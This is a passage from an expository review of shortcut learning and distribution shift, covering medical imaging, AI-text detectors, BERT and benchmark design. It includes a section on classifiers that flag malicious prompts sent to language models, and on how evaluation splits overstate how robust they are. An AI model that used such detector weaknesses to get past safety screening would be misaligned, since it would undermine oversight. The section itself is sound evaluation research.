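The classifiers' ranking at Indiana is the reverse of their internal ranking. Their internal gains are about what one would expect if they used the hospital as a shortcut. Knowing only the hospital gives an AUROC of about 0.76 when the two hospitals' rates are 9.9% and 0.1%, 0.71 when they are 9% and 1%, and 0.5 when they are equal.

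The evidence for the cause is strong because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly and held the overall rate and the number of patients from each hospital constant. In terms of Li's model, they made the shortcut more predictive and left the stable feature unchanged. The evidence for the reversed order is weaker. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals for the top and bottom classifiers there (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap widely. Each classifier's internal score also comes from test films with the same imbalance as its training cohort, so no single in-domain test compared all five. The result applies most directly to developers deciding how to assemble a training set.

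Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films without error, and among portable films, pneumonia was more common in those from inpatients (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the films by hand.

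### Heart murmurs in children and adults

The pneumonia study ranked classifiers trained on different datasets. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (Kutlu and Çolak, 2026) compares nine neural networks that classify heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal. Kutlu and Çolak trained all nine on the same collection, CirCor, which has recordings from 753 young patients, and tested them without adjustment on two others, CinC and Yaseen. CinC contains 3,240 recordings, mostly from adults, made with various equipment in various places. Yaseen contains 1,000 clean recordings from educational and online sources, of which 800 come from people with one of four valve diseases.

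| Network | CirCor (in-domain) | CinC | Yaseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.903 (1st) | 0.727 (3rd) | 0.806 (7th) |
| Hybrid-KAN | 0.900 (2nd) | 0.571 (7th) | 0.909 (2nd) |
| Hybrid-MLP | 0.889 (3rd) | 0.508 (9th) | 0.882 (4th) |
| MaxViT | 0.865 (4th) | 0.729 (2nd) | 0.821 (6th) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.862 (joint 5th) | 0.738 (1st) | 0.485 (8th) |
| PCG-MambaConformer | 0.862 (joint 5th) | 0.601 (5th) | 0.985 (1st) |
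| 1D-CNN | 0.832 (7th) | 0.513 (8th) | 0.891 (3rd) |
| 2D-CNN | 0.830 (8th) | 0.667 (4th) | 0.255 (9th) |
| ResNet1D | 0.823 (9th) | 0.579 (6th) | 0.852 (5th) |

CNN-BiLSTM, the in-domain leader, scored much lower on CinC, but EfficientNet-B0 and MaxViT beat it only by margins too small to distinguish from chance. Hybrid-KAN dropped from second in-domain to seventh on CinC, and Hybrid-MLP dropped from third to last, barely better than guessing. EfficientNet-B0 rose from joint fifth to first, MaxViT from fourth to second, 2D-CNN from eighth to fourth, and ResNet1D from ninth to sixth.

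CNN-BiLSTM did lose its lead on Yaseen, falling from first place to seventh. Kutlu and Çolak's own network, PCG-MambaConformer, rose from joint fifth to first, with a statistically clear lead over all the others. 1D-CNN rose from seventh to third and ResNet1D from ninth to fifth. Hybrid-KAN kept second place, and Hybrid-MLP slipped to fourth. MaxViT, EfficientNet-B0 and 2D-CNN fell to sixth, eighth and ninth. 2D-CNN's AUROC of 0.255 means that it usually scored normal recordings above abnormal ones.

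The four networks that did best on CinC did worst on Yaseen. The rank correlation between scores on these two external collections is about −0.65, compared with 0.03 between CirCor and CinC and 0.16 between CirCor and Yaseen. These are rough figures for only nine networks, but a developer who used either external collection to choose a network for the other would have done worse than one who relied on the in-domain score.

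Some of these differences could be luck. CNN-BiLSTM's in-domain lead over PCG-MambaConformer was 0.041, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also used one base seed for the main comparison. They calculated each reported external score from the averaged predictions of five copies of the network, trained on different parts of CirCor. On Yaseen, the AUROCs of the individual PCG-MambaConformer copies ranged from 0.825 to 0.991.

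Kutlu and Çolak discuss several possible causes, including that "abnormal" means different things in the collections. In CirCor it means a definite or possible murmur, but in CinC it means a confirmed heart diagnosis, which includes coronary artery disease that often produces no murmur. This concept shift limits how well any murmur detector can do on CinC, but it does not explain why performance fell more for some networks than for others.

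The patients' ages are another possible cause. To test this, the researchers reversed the direction, training two of the networks on CinC and testing them on the children's recordings. CNN-BiLSTM scored 0.677 and PCG-MambaConformer 0.612, not far from their scores in the original direction, so the difficulty is not specific to moving from children to adults.

The paper suggests that the order changed because networks using spectrograms (pictures of a sound's frequencies over time) are less sensitive to differences between recording devices. The three networks that use only spectrograms were among the worst four on Yaseen but came first, second and fourth on CinC. These rankings are consistent with the explanation, but no experiment isolates this cause. PCG-MambaConformer combines four branches that process the sound in different forms, and removing any one of them lowered its AUROC on Yaseen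 from 0.985 to between 0.849 and 0.977. This supports the idea that combining the branches helped on clean recordings.

On Yaseen, CNN-BiLSTM detected 92.5% of recordings with aortic stenosis, which produces a loud murmur, but only 5.5% of those with mitral valve prolapse, which often produces just a click.

A further experiment excluded the 131 CirCor recordings in which the annotator could not confidently rule out a murmur, which the main study had counted as abnormal. After CNN-BiLSTM was retrained without them, its in-domain AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.965, but its AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.662 on CinC and from 0.806 to 0.483 on Yaseen. Part of the in-domain gain came from an easier test, which no longer included the unclear recordings. The two external tests had not changed, so a change in test difficulty does not explain the losses there. PCG-MambaConformer also improved in-domain and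 got worse on both external collections.

### AI-written text that imitates an author

An AUROC as low as 2D-CNN's 0.255 suggests that a classifier relies on something whose meaning has reversed. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, investigated this in programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Seven of their detectors need no training on labelled examples. They compute a score from the probabilities that a reference language model assigns to the words. The researchers also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as a detector. (Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a new task.)

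The general test, M4, contains text from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit together with machine-written counterparts. For the new domain, Gao and colleagues took passages by seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They then trained three language models further on each author's books and had them imitate that author. The AUROCs below are averages over the models that generated the text.

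| Detector | General text | Literary imitations |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned on M4) | 0.999 | 0.533 |
| Lastde | 0.917 | 0.660 |
| Lastde++ | 0.906 | 0.492 |
| DetectLRR | 0.873 | 0.353 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.845 | 0.201 |
| LogRank | 0.829 | 0.272 |
| Log-Likelihood | 0.799 | 0.256 |
| Entropy | 0.349 | 0.611 |

RoBERTa is the only detector with a training domain in the strict sense. It led in that domain with an almost perfect score, but its score fell very far on the new text, below those of Lastde and Entropy. Among the seven other detectors, Lastde came first on both kinds of text and Entropy rose from last to second, while five of the seven fell below 0.5.

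A developer who chose a detector by its results on general text could have done worse than the averages suggest. Fast-DetectGPT was the best of the seven detectors on general text from three of the four generators, including ChatGPT, but the worst on literary imitations from all four. Its average score on the imitations was 0.201. Reversing its answers would have raised that to 0.799, but the developer would have needed some labelled examples of the new text to know to do so.

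Gao and colleagues traced the failure to a feature that separates human from machine text in opposite directions in the two domains. They recorded the internal activations of GPT-2, a small language model, as it processed texts of all four kinds. Let v_G be the difference between a machine text and a human text in the general domain, and v_S the same difference among the imitations. The researchers looked for the direction w, of length 1, that makes the sum of

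(w·v_G)(w·v_S)

over many sets of texts as small as possible. A negative product means that machine text lies on one side of human text in the general domain and on the other side among the imitations. They then measured how far apart human and machine texts lay along this direction in 45 subsets of the data. For six of the seven detectors, the rank correlation between this difference and AUROC was stronger than −0.77. For Entropy, which improved on the imitations, it was about 0.6.

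Because the correlation could have another explanation, the researchers also shuffled the words of human texts into nonsense and split the shuffled texts into two groups by their position along w. The detectors still separated the two groups, with average AUROCs above 0.6 for six detectors and below 0.4 for Entropy. When the researchers split the texts along an unrelated direction, the detectors performed close to chance.

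The feature seems to reflect how varied a text is. On one measure of word variety, human text scored 10.0 and machine text 6.6 in the general data, but human text scored 12.0 and machine text 13.1 in the imitation data. A detector that treats low variety as a sign of machine text would therefore tend to label the human text in the imitation data as machine-written.

These tests are good evidence that the detectors depend on the feature. They are weaker evidence that personal style reversed it, because the literary set also used different generating models, trained in a different way. In a second test, larger models imitated bloggers from a few sample posts, without further training. Fast-DetectGPT still had an AUROC of 0.995 on imitations by Qwen2.5-72B and 0.846 on those by Claude 4, but only 0.576 on those by GPT-4o. Imitating a style therefore did not always reverse the feature.

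### A hundred runs of BERT

The best-known early example from language processing is a case of underspecification, in which models that perform about equally well in their training domain differ on new data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

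On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of examples. The researchers then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. A classifier that relies on shared words will predict that one does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

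The 100 runs differed mostly on one of the six main categories of HANS, the one in which shared words point to the wrong answer. Even the best run did only moderately better than guessing on the swapped sentences, so none had fully learned to use word order.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end at many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Juneja and colleagues examined the same 100 models. Grouping the models by their results on the shared-word sentences gave essentially the same two groups as grouping them by *basin*. Two models are in the same basin if a path of intermediate weights connects them without a large rise in error. The models that had learned some grammar were therefore a different kind of solution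 from those that relied on shared words. This does not explain why a particular run ended up in one basin and not the other.

Picking the run with the best in-domain score would have helped little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the same size of BERT on another language task. The top 15% of runs on the validation data beat the average on the test data by only 0.09 percentage points, even though both sets came from the same source. Most of the visible differences between runs came from the particular examples in each set. For a larger version of BERT, the real differences between runs were about ten times as large.

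### Leaders that stayed in front

In other comparisons, scores fell sharply on new data but the same classifier stayed in first place. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained twelve detectors of AI-written text on each of two collections and tested them on both. ELI5 pairs answers by Reddit users with answers by the language model Mistral-7B. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, on subjects including finance and medicine. The table gives AUROCs for five of the detectors.

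| Detector | Trained on ELI5, tested on ELI5 | Trained on ELI5, tested on HC3 | Trained on HC3, tested on HC3 | Trained on HC3, tested on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.9998 | 0.966 | 0.9994 | 0.974 |
| XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.904 | 0.9996 | 0.863 |
| 1D-CNN | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.9995 | 0.830 |
| Random forest | 0.962 | 0.634 | 0.977 | 0.783 |
| Logistic regression | 0.845 | 0.743 | 0.888 | 0.741 |

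Among the detectors trained on ELI5, RoBERTa performed best on both ELI5 and HC3, followed on HC3 by three other fine-tuned language models of the same general type. Lower in the ranking, the random forest, which combines many decision trees, beat logistic regression by 0.117 on ELI5 but trailed it by 0.109 on HC3, although both used the same 22 measurements of each text. Baidya and colleagues suspect that the random forest had fitted surface statistics specific to one collection, but they did not test this. Text length cannot be the main reason, because they had matched human and machine answers to within 20% of each other's word count.

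Another near tie, between two detectors trained on HC3, did not hold on new data. XGBoost, which also combines decision trees, led RoBERTa by 0.0002 on HC3, but on ELI5 it came sixth of the twelve and RoBERTa came first. RoBERTa was first at ranking the ELI5 texts by score, but it classified only 79.7% of them correctly, against 88.4% for DistilBERT, a smaller model, because it gave high scores to too many human answers.

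*Beyond Accuracy* (Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi, 2026) compared six models for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the retina, using four datasets and five random seeds. A random forest that combined features from a neural network with hand-designed ones had the best average AUROC within datasets, 0.897. It was also the best of the six when trained on one dataset and tested on another, but its average AUROC fell to 0.580. Choosing a model by its within-dataset AUROC would therefore have picked the best of the six for new data, but that model would still have been of little use at a new clinic.

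Both studies of text detectors fine-tuned RoBERTa and reached in-domain AUROCs above 0.999. The detector trained on Mistral's answers kept an AUROC of 0.966 on ChatGPT's answers, while the one trained on general text dropped to 0.533 on literary imitations.

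## Building a test that contains the change

The RoBERTa detectors had to be tested on text from outside their training domain to reveal how far their scores could fall. A developer can check for such a fall before deploying a classifier, but needs test data that differ from the training data in the ways future data might. Often the developer already has suitable data and only needs to split them differently. A random split puts films from every hospital into both the training and test sets, so a classifier that has learned to recognise the hospital can use this to raise its test score.

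### Four ways to build the test

The most direct method is to hold out whole sources. A developer with films from five hospitals trains the classifier five times, each time on four hospitals, and tests it on the one left out. Some public datasets are already split this way. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the split for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, so a classifier that relies on how the first three stained their slides may do badly on the test.

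Splitting data by time means training on older cases and testing on newer ones. Hand's comparison of loan models used this kind of split and showed the decision tree's advantage fading, which a random split of all the customers would have hidden.

An external dataset is one that other people collected, often for another purpose. Zech and colleagues, for example, tested their pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from Indiana. Such a dataset usually differs from the training data in many ways at once, which makes the test realistic but makes the cause of a drop in performance hard to identify.

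The developer can also keep the same sources but change how the source, or another suspected shortcut, relates to the label. If most abnormal training films come from one of two hospitals, the test set can take most of its abnormal films from the other. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the original test set, a balanced one in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images have a combination of shortcut and label that was rare in training. A classifier that ignores the shortcut should score about the same on all three.

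| Test | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole sources | One training run per source, each with less data | Changes that none of the sources contains, such as a new type of scanner |
| Split by time | Training loses the newest cases, whose labels may also arrive late | Changes that have not happened yet, and differences between places |
| External dataset | Getting access to the data and labelling them consistently | Any shift other than the one it happens to contain |
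| Vary the link between source and label | A record of each case's source, and many discarded cases | Shortcuts that nobody recorded, and changes in the inputs themselves |

### Held-out datasets of malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much the choice of split matters for classifiers of malicious prompts, texts meant to make a language model do something it should refuse. The benchmark's 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Each classifier was a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on the internal activations of a language model processing the prompt.

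Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time. The table gives the AUROC for classifiers built on four language models.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Held-out datasets | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
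| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |

Cross-validation overstated performance by 8.0 to 16.5 points and was little help in ranking the four classifiers. The Llama classifier was narrowly last in cross-validation but second on held-out datasets, far ahead of both Qwen classifiers. The Gemma classifier came first in both evaluations, so a developer who relied on cross-validation would still have picked the best one.

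A conventional test set would not have revealed the problem. Six of the datasets had official test sets, and the Llama classifier was 1.2 to 25.4 points more accurate on these than it was on the same datasets when the whole dataset was left out of its training data. Each gap is approximate because the two accuracies come from different samples of the dataset.

Shortcut use is only one possible cause of the gap. Removing a dataset from the training data stops the classifier from learning to recognise that dataset, but also removes any kind of prompt that only that dataset contained. The pooled AUROC can also be lower just because it combines scores from separately trained classifiers, which may not share a scale. Fomin adds that the test can be too easy when several datasets were collected in the same way. The test also doesn't measure how well the classifier resists people who adapt their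 prompts to evade it.

### Guessing the source

An easier warning test needs no held-out source. The developer trains a second model on the same inputs to predict which source each case came from. In Fomin's benchmark, such a model identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts using one representation of the activations and 89.1% using another. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been correct for only about a seventh of the prompts.

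Recognising the source helps a classifier only if the source also predicts the label. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, separate these two conditions. Let u be the features of an input that do not depend on the label, such as a hospital's way of marking films. What they reveal about the label y through the source z is

P(y | u) = Σ P(y | z) · P(z | u), summed over all sources z.

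The first factor is how common each label is in each source. The second, P(z | u), is how well these features identify the source, which the guessing test tries to measure. Suppose the markings identify the hospital with certainty. If 40% of films are abnormal at one hospital and 10% at the other, the markings change the estimated chance of disease to 40% or 10%. If the rate is 25% at both, the estimate is 25% wherever the film came from, so the markings are useless as a shortcut.

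The developer should therefore also calculate how well the source alone predicts the label. Of the datasets that Fomin held out, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Based on the study's counts, a rule that ignored the text and ranked prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.97, which makes a cross-validation score of 0.996 much less impressive.

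Even then, the classifier may not depend on the source. Fomin examined 50 heavily weighted features in one version of the classifier and found 14 whose weights fell sharply or changed sign when one of the datasets was left out of training. Removing all 14 changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features could take their place. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

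Some of the activations that help identify the dataset also seem to help identify malicious content. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another.

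A model can also succeed at the guessing test just by correctly recognising disease, if one hospital sends only abnormal films and another only normal ones. Using only normal films in the test avoids this problem.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) applies the same logic in another simple check, auditing a collection of fake news with classifiers that use only metadata or very small samples. If a classifier can label articles correctly without their text, the collection needs a closer look before anyone trusts a high score on it.

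### Changing the link between source and label in steps

Tan and colleagues define *provenance shift* as a change in how common each label is within each source. In one of their examples, a site selects clinical notes for training in a way that makes mentions of substance abuse common. Later it sends notes from its normal work, where such mentions are much rarer. A classifier that recognises the site's notes may then report too many cases.

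Their toolkit builds tests with different amounts of provenance shift, for text classifiers with two classes and two sources. It controls the link with a single number:

α = P(positive | source 1) / P(positive | source 0).

In the experiments, half of the cases in training and in every test are positive, and half come from each source, so neither the overall share of positives nor the mix of sources can explain a drop in performance. These constraints determine the share of positives in each source. The last column shows how a classifier would perform if it had learned in training to use only the source.

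| log₁₀ α | Positives in source 1 | Positives in source 0 | Accuracy using only the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| −0.6 (training) | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% | 9% |

Testing in steps can show where two classifiers switch rank. Suppose classifier F is right on 95% of cases with a combination of source and label that was common in training, and on 60% of the others. Classifier G is right on 82% of both groups. At the training setting, where 80% of cases have a common combination, F scores 88% and G 82%. F drops to 77.5% when log₁₀ α is 0 and to 67% when it is 0.6, while G stays at 82%. F is more accurate only when the common combinations make up more than about 63% of cases.

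Tan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect drug abuse in clinical notes, deaths among hospital patients, and hate speech. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where a classifier does worst, which developers often prefer to average accuracy as a guide to robustness. Across five training runs with different seeds, in-domain worst-group accuracy did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy after the shift. The score after the shift never came close to the in-domain score at any point in training, so stopping earlier would not have solved the problem.

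The setting of α, by contrast, explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three datasets. Much of this fit follows from the design, because the toolkit changes only the mix of cases. The classifier's accuracy within a source is therefore an average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases from that source, weighted according to α. In real use, a clinic that begins to see different patients will probably also write different notes. A steep fall in accuracy as α changes still means the classifier relies heavily on the source.

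The most effective remedy on average was to discard training cases until source and label were unrelated. At a log₁₀ α of 0.6, this raised the average worst-group accuracy across the three datasets from 0.57 to 0.65. Tan and colleagues trained at only one setting and advise others to test shifts in both directions because the results may differ.

### When a new source cannot expose a shortcut

Data from a new source reveals a shortcut only if relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy there. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives a simple example using ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours are artificially linked to the label. The link is +90% in one domain, +80% in another and −90% in a third. Standard methods are accurate when either of the first two domains is held out, because colour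 still helps there, but they do poorly when the third is held out. A developer who had data from only the two positive domains would not detect the reliance on colour.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) describe the idea in words, requiring the correlation between the spurious features and the label either to reverse in the new data or to become weak enough relative to the noise.

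A similar condition applies in Li's two-feature model, where the shortcut must become less predictive than the stable feature. If it weakens by less than that, the classifier that uses it still scores higher on the test.

Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark *misspecified* if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but contains no harmful change in them. They prove that accuracy on the line, the usual tendency for models with higher in-domain accuracy to do better in other domains, disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions for being well specified. They audited leading out-of-domain datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, two standard collections.

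This result affects how to read *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), an influential comparison of training methods. The paper introduced DomainBed and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best specialised methods on all seven of its datasets. If a dataset contains no harmful change in a shortcut, a method that removes shortcuts has little to gain on it, so a tie there is weak evidence that the method would fail where the shortcut does mislead.

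A misspecified benchmark can still be useful. If a hospital's future films resemble those in the benchmark, the in-domain leader is the right choice, and a harsher test could lead the developer to reject it needlessly. Using only benchmarks in which the usual pattern breaks down would also exaggerate how often the ranking reverses. But a benchmark that shows the pattern overall may still contain harmful cases, since Salaudeen and colleagues found large subsets where the trend was reversed in their study of aggregation.

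For new benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the data without any action by the researchers. Knowing the suspected shortcut also helps in choosing test data. Stanford HAI describes a dataset in which X-rays of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after making the diagnosis. X-rays from another hospital would not expose a classifier that relies on the tube if most patients there had also been treated already. The test needs X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment.

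### Shifted tests that disagree

Even if a test contains one harmful shift, its results may not predict how a model will handle a different one. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven datasets from other sources. The table shows the accuracy, averaged over three runs, of the largest model from each of two families, OPT and OLMo2, after training on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset. Guessing gives 50%.

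| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B does well on MNLI but is no better than guessing on PAWS. A developer who tested only on SciTail would have chosen OPT 30B, which leads there by 16 points, while one who tested only on WNLI would have chosen OLMo2 32B, which leads there by 22. OLMo2 32B, the in-domain leader, is far ahead on three of the seven tests and far behind on one.

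A better model tends to score higher on every test, so two tests can agree just because both reflect general quality. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues recorded a model's scores at many points during fine-tuning, used the in-domain score to predict each out-of-domain score, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The *partial correlation* between two tests is corr(e₁, e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are these differences for the two tests. It is positive if a model that does better than predicted on one test usually does better than predicted on the other.

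The study found no consistent pattern. The partial correlation between two tests could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. These correlations are across stages of training within one model, so they do not directly measure how often two tests would lead to different choices of model. The study also covers only one task, with at most 128 training examples.

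A poorly chosen external test can be a worse guide than the in-domain score. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared question-answering models all trained on the SQuAD dataset. They ranked the models by how little each relied on five known shortcuts, measuring reliance as the drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions that the shortcut could not solve. The rank correlation between this ranking and a ranking by ordinary accuracy was 0.70 for SQuAD itself and above 0.8 for TriviaQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions.

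One possible reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD did. Shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best external test. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affected the scores more than shortcuts did.

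### Checks before trusting the result

Several mistakes can make a shifted test too easy or its result misleading. Before relying on one, a developer should:

- Keep all data from one patient, device or recording session on the same side of the split, and search for near-duplicates across sources. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), a study of encrypted network traffic, warns that a grouped split still depends on the choice of group. Grouping by patient, for example, does not separate scanners.
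- Decide in advance how to choose the model's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a training method as incomplete without such a rule. If the developer tunes the settings on the held-out hospital, that hospital is no longer a fair test, so tuning needs a different source.
- Find out what data went into any pretrained model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) identifies pretrained weights as a possible leak of test information. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, raise the same concern about models trained on huge web collections, which may already include the supposedly new domain.
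- Ask the same experts to label a sample from every source by one written rule. If their labels differ from the originals more in one source than in another, part of the fall in accuracy may come from the definitions. Where the relation between inputs and labels really does differ, hiding the source from the classifier can be a mistake. *Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that adding information about the source to the inputs then works better than ordinary training on pooled data.
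- Compare how common each label is. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) gives figures for five datasets of facial movements. One movement has a prevalence of 59.4% in one dataset and 1.1% in another, a difference that can change F1 by itself.
- Count the sources as well as the cases. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) shows for linear regression that a model can have a high error in new domains when there are fewer training domains than dimensions in which the domains differ.

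Testing on too few sources also makes the result uncertain. Suppose a classifier scores 90%, 80% and 70% at three held-out hospitals, with 10,000 films from each. Each figure is accurate to about one percentage point for its own hospital. But if the three are a random sample of hospitals, a 95% confidence interval for average accuracy across all hospitals extends about 25 points either side of 80%. Adding more films from the same three hospitals would barely narrow the interval.

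## Comparing candidates on old and new data

A developer with a shifted test set can score every candidate on both that set and held-out data from the training domain. Plotting the two scores against each other shows whether in-domain accuracy is a good guide for choosing a candidate. Researchers have done this with tens of thousands of models. In many of the plots the points form a rising line, in some they show no clear pattern, and in a few they form a falling line, meaning that models with higher in-domain accuracy tend to do worse on the new data.

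### Drawing the plot

In a scatter plot of the candidates, each dot shows one candidate's in-domain accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the new data on the vertical axis. Candidates on the diagonal are equally accurate on both, and those below it are less accurate on the new data. If the dots rise from left to right, the candidates that are more accurate in-domain are also more accurate on the new data, even if they all lie far below the diagonal.

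A one-point gain in accuracy removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half. Researchers therefore often stretch both axes with the *probit* function, Φ⁻¹. It turns an accuracy p into the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

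Suppose the probit after a shift is always 0.8 times the probit before it, minus 0.2. Three candidates on this invented line would score as follows.

| In-domain accuracy | Probit | Probit after the shift | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 72.6% |
| 93.3% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 84.1% |
| 97.7% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 91.9% |

Each extra point in-domain goes with about 1.3 extra points on the new data between the first two candidates, and about 1.8 between the last two, so a straight line on probit axes is a curve on ordinary axes. The probit conversion never changes the order of two candidates, so it can't create or hide a reversal.

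The usual measure of how closely the dots follow a line is R², the share of the variation in out-of-domain scores that the line accounts for. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compare ordinary and probit axes using 66 ImageNet models and the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues collected. A line on ordinary axes has an R² of 0.988 and misses one model by 4.4 percentage points. On probit axes, R² is 0.998 and the largest miss is one point. But two straight pieces on ordinary axes fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.997, so the probit scale is convenient but not necessary.

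### Five patterns

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues describe four patterns they saw in such plots. Teney and colleagues add a fifth, the falling line.

| Pattern | Example | Usual explanation | In-domain accuracy as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Trained on clip art, tested on sketches (DomainNet) | A mild shift | Good |
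| Vertical line | Trained on sketches, tested on photographs (PACS) | Underspecification, with many models tied in-domain | Cannot separate the candidates |
| Flat line near the bottom | Trained on infographics, tested on quick drawings (DomainNet) | Almost nothing carries over | Irrelevant, since every candidate fails |
| No trend | Trained on wildlife photographs from one place, tested on another (Terra Incognita) | Underspecification, with more spread in-domain | Poor |
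| Falling line | Trained on tissue images from some hospitals, tested on another (Camelyon17) | Training rewards features that mislead after the shift | Misleading |

Teney and colleagues suggest that these patterns depend on the size of the shift, in an order they call informal. Mild shifts produce rising lines, larger ones produce vertical lines or clouds, still larger ones produce falling lines, and the most severe produce flat lines. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because in simulations by Sanyal and colleagues the direction of the shift determined whether the line rose or fell.

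### Straight lines across thousands of models

The main evidence for trusting in-domain accuracy comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from random forests and nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested them in and out of domain. These are some of their results, with R² on probit axes.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
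|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The new ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | The same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
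| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

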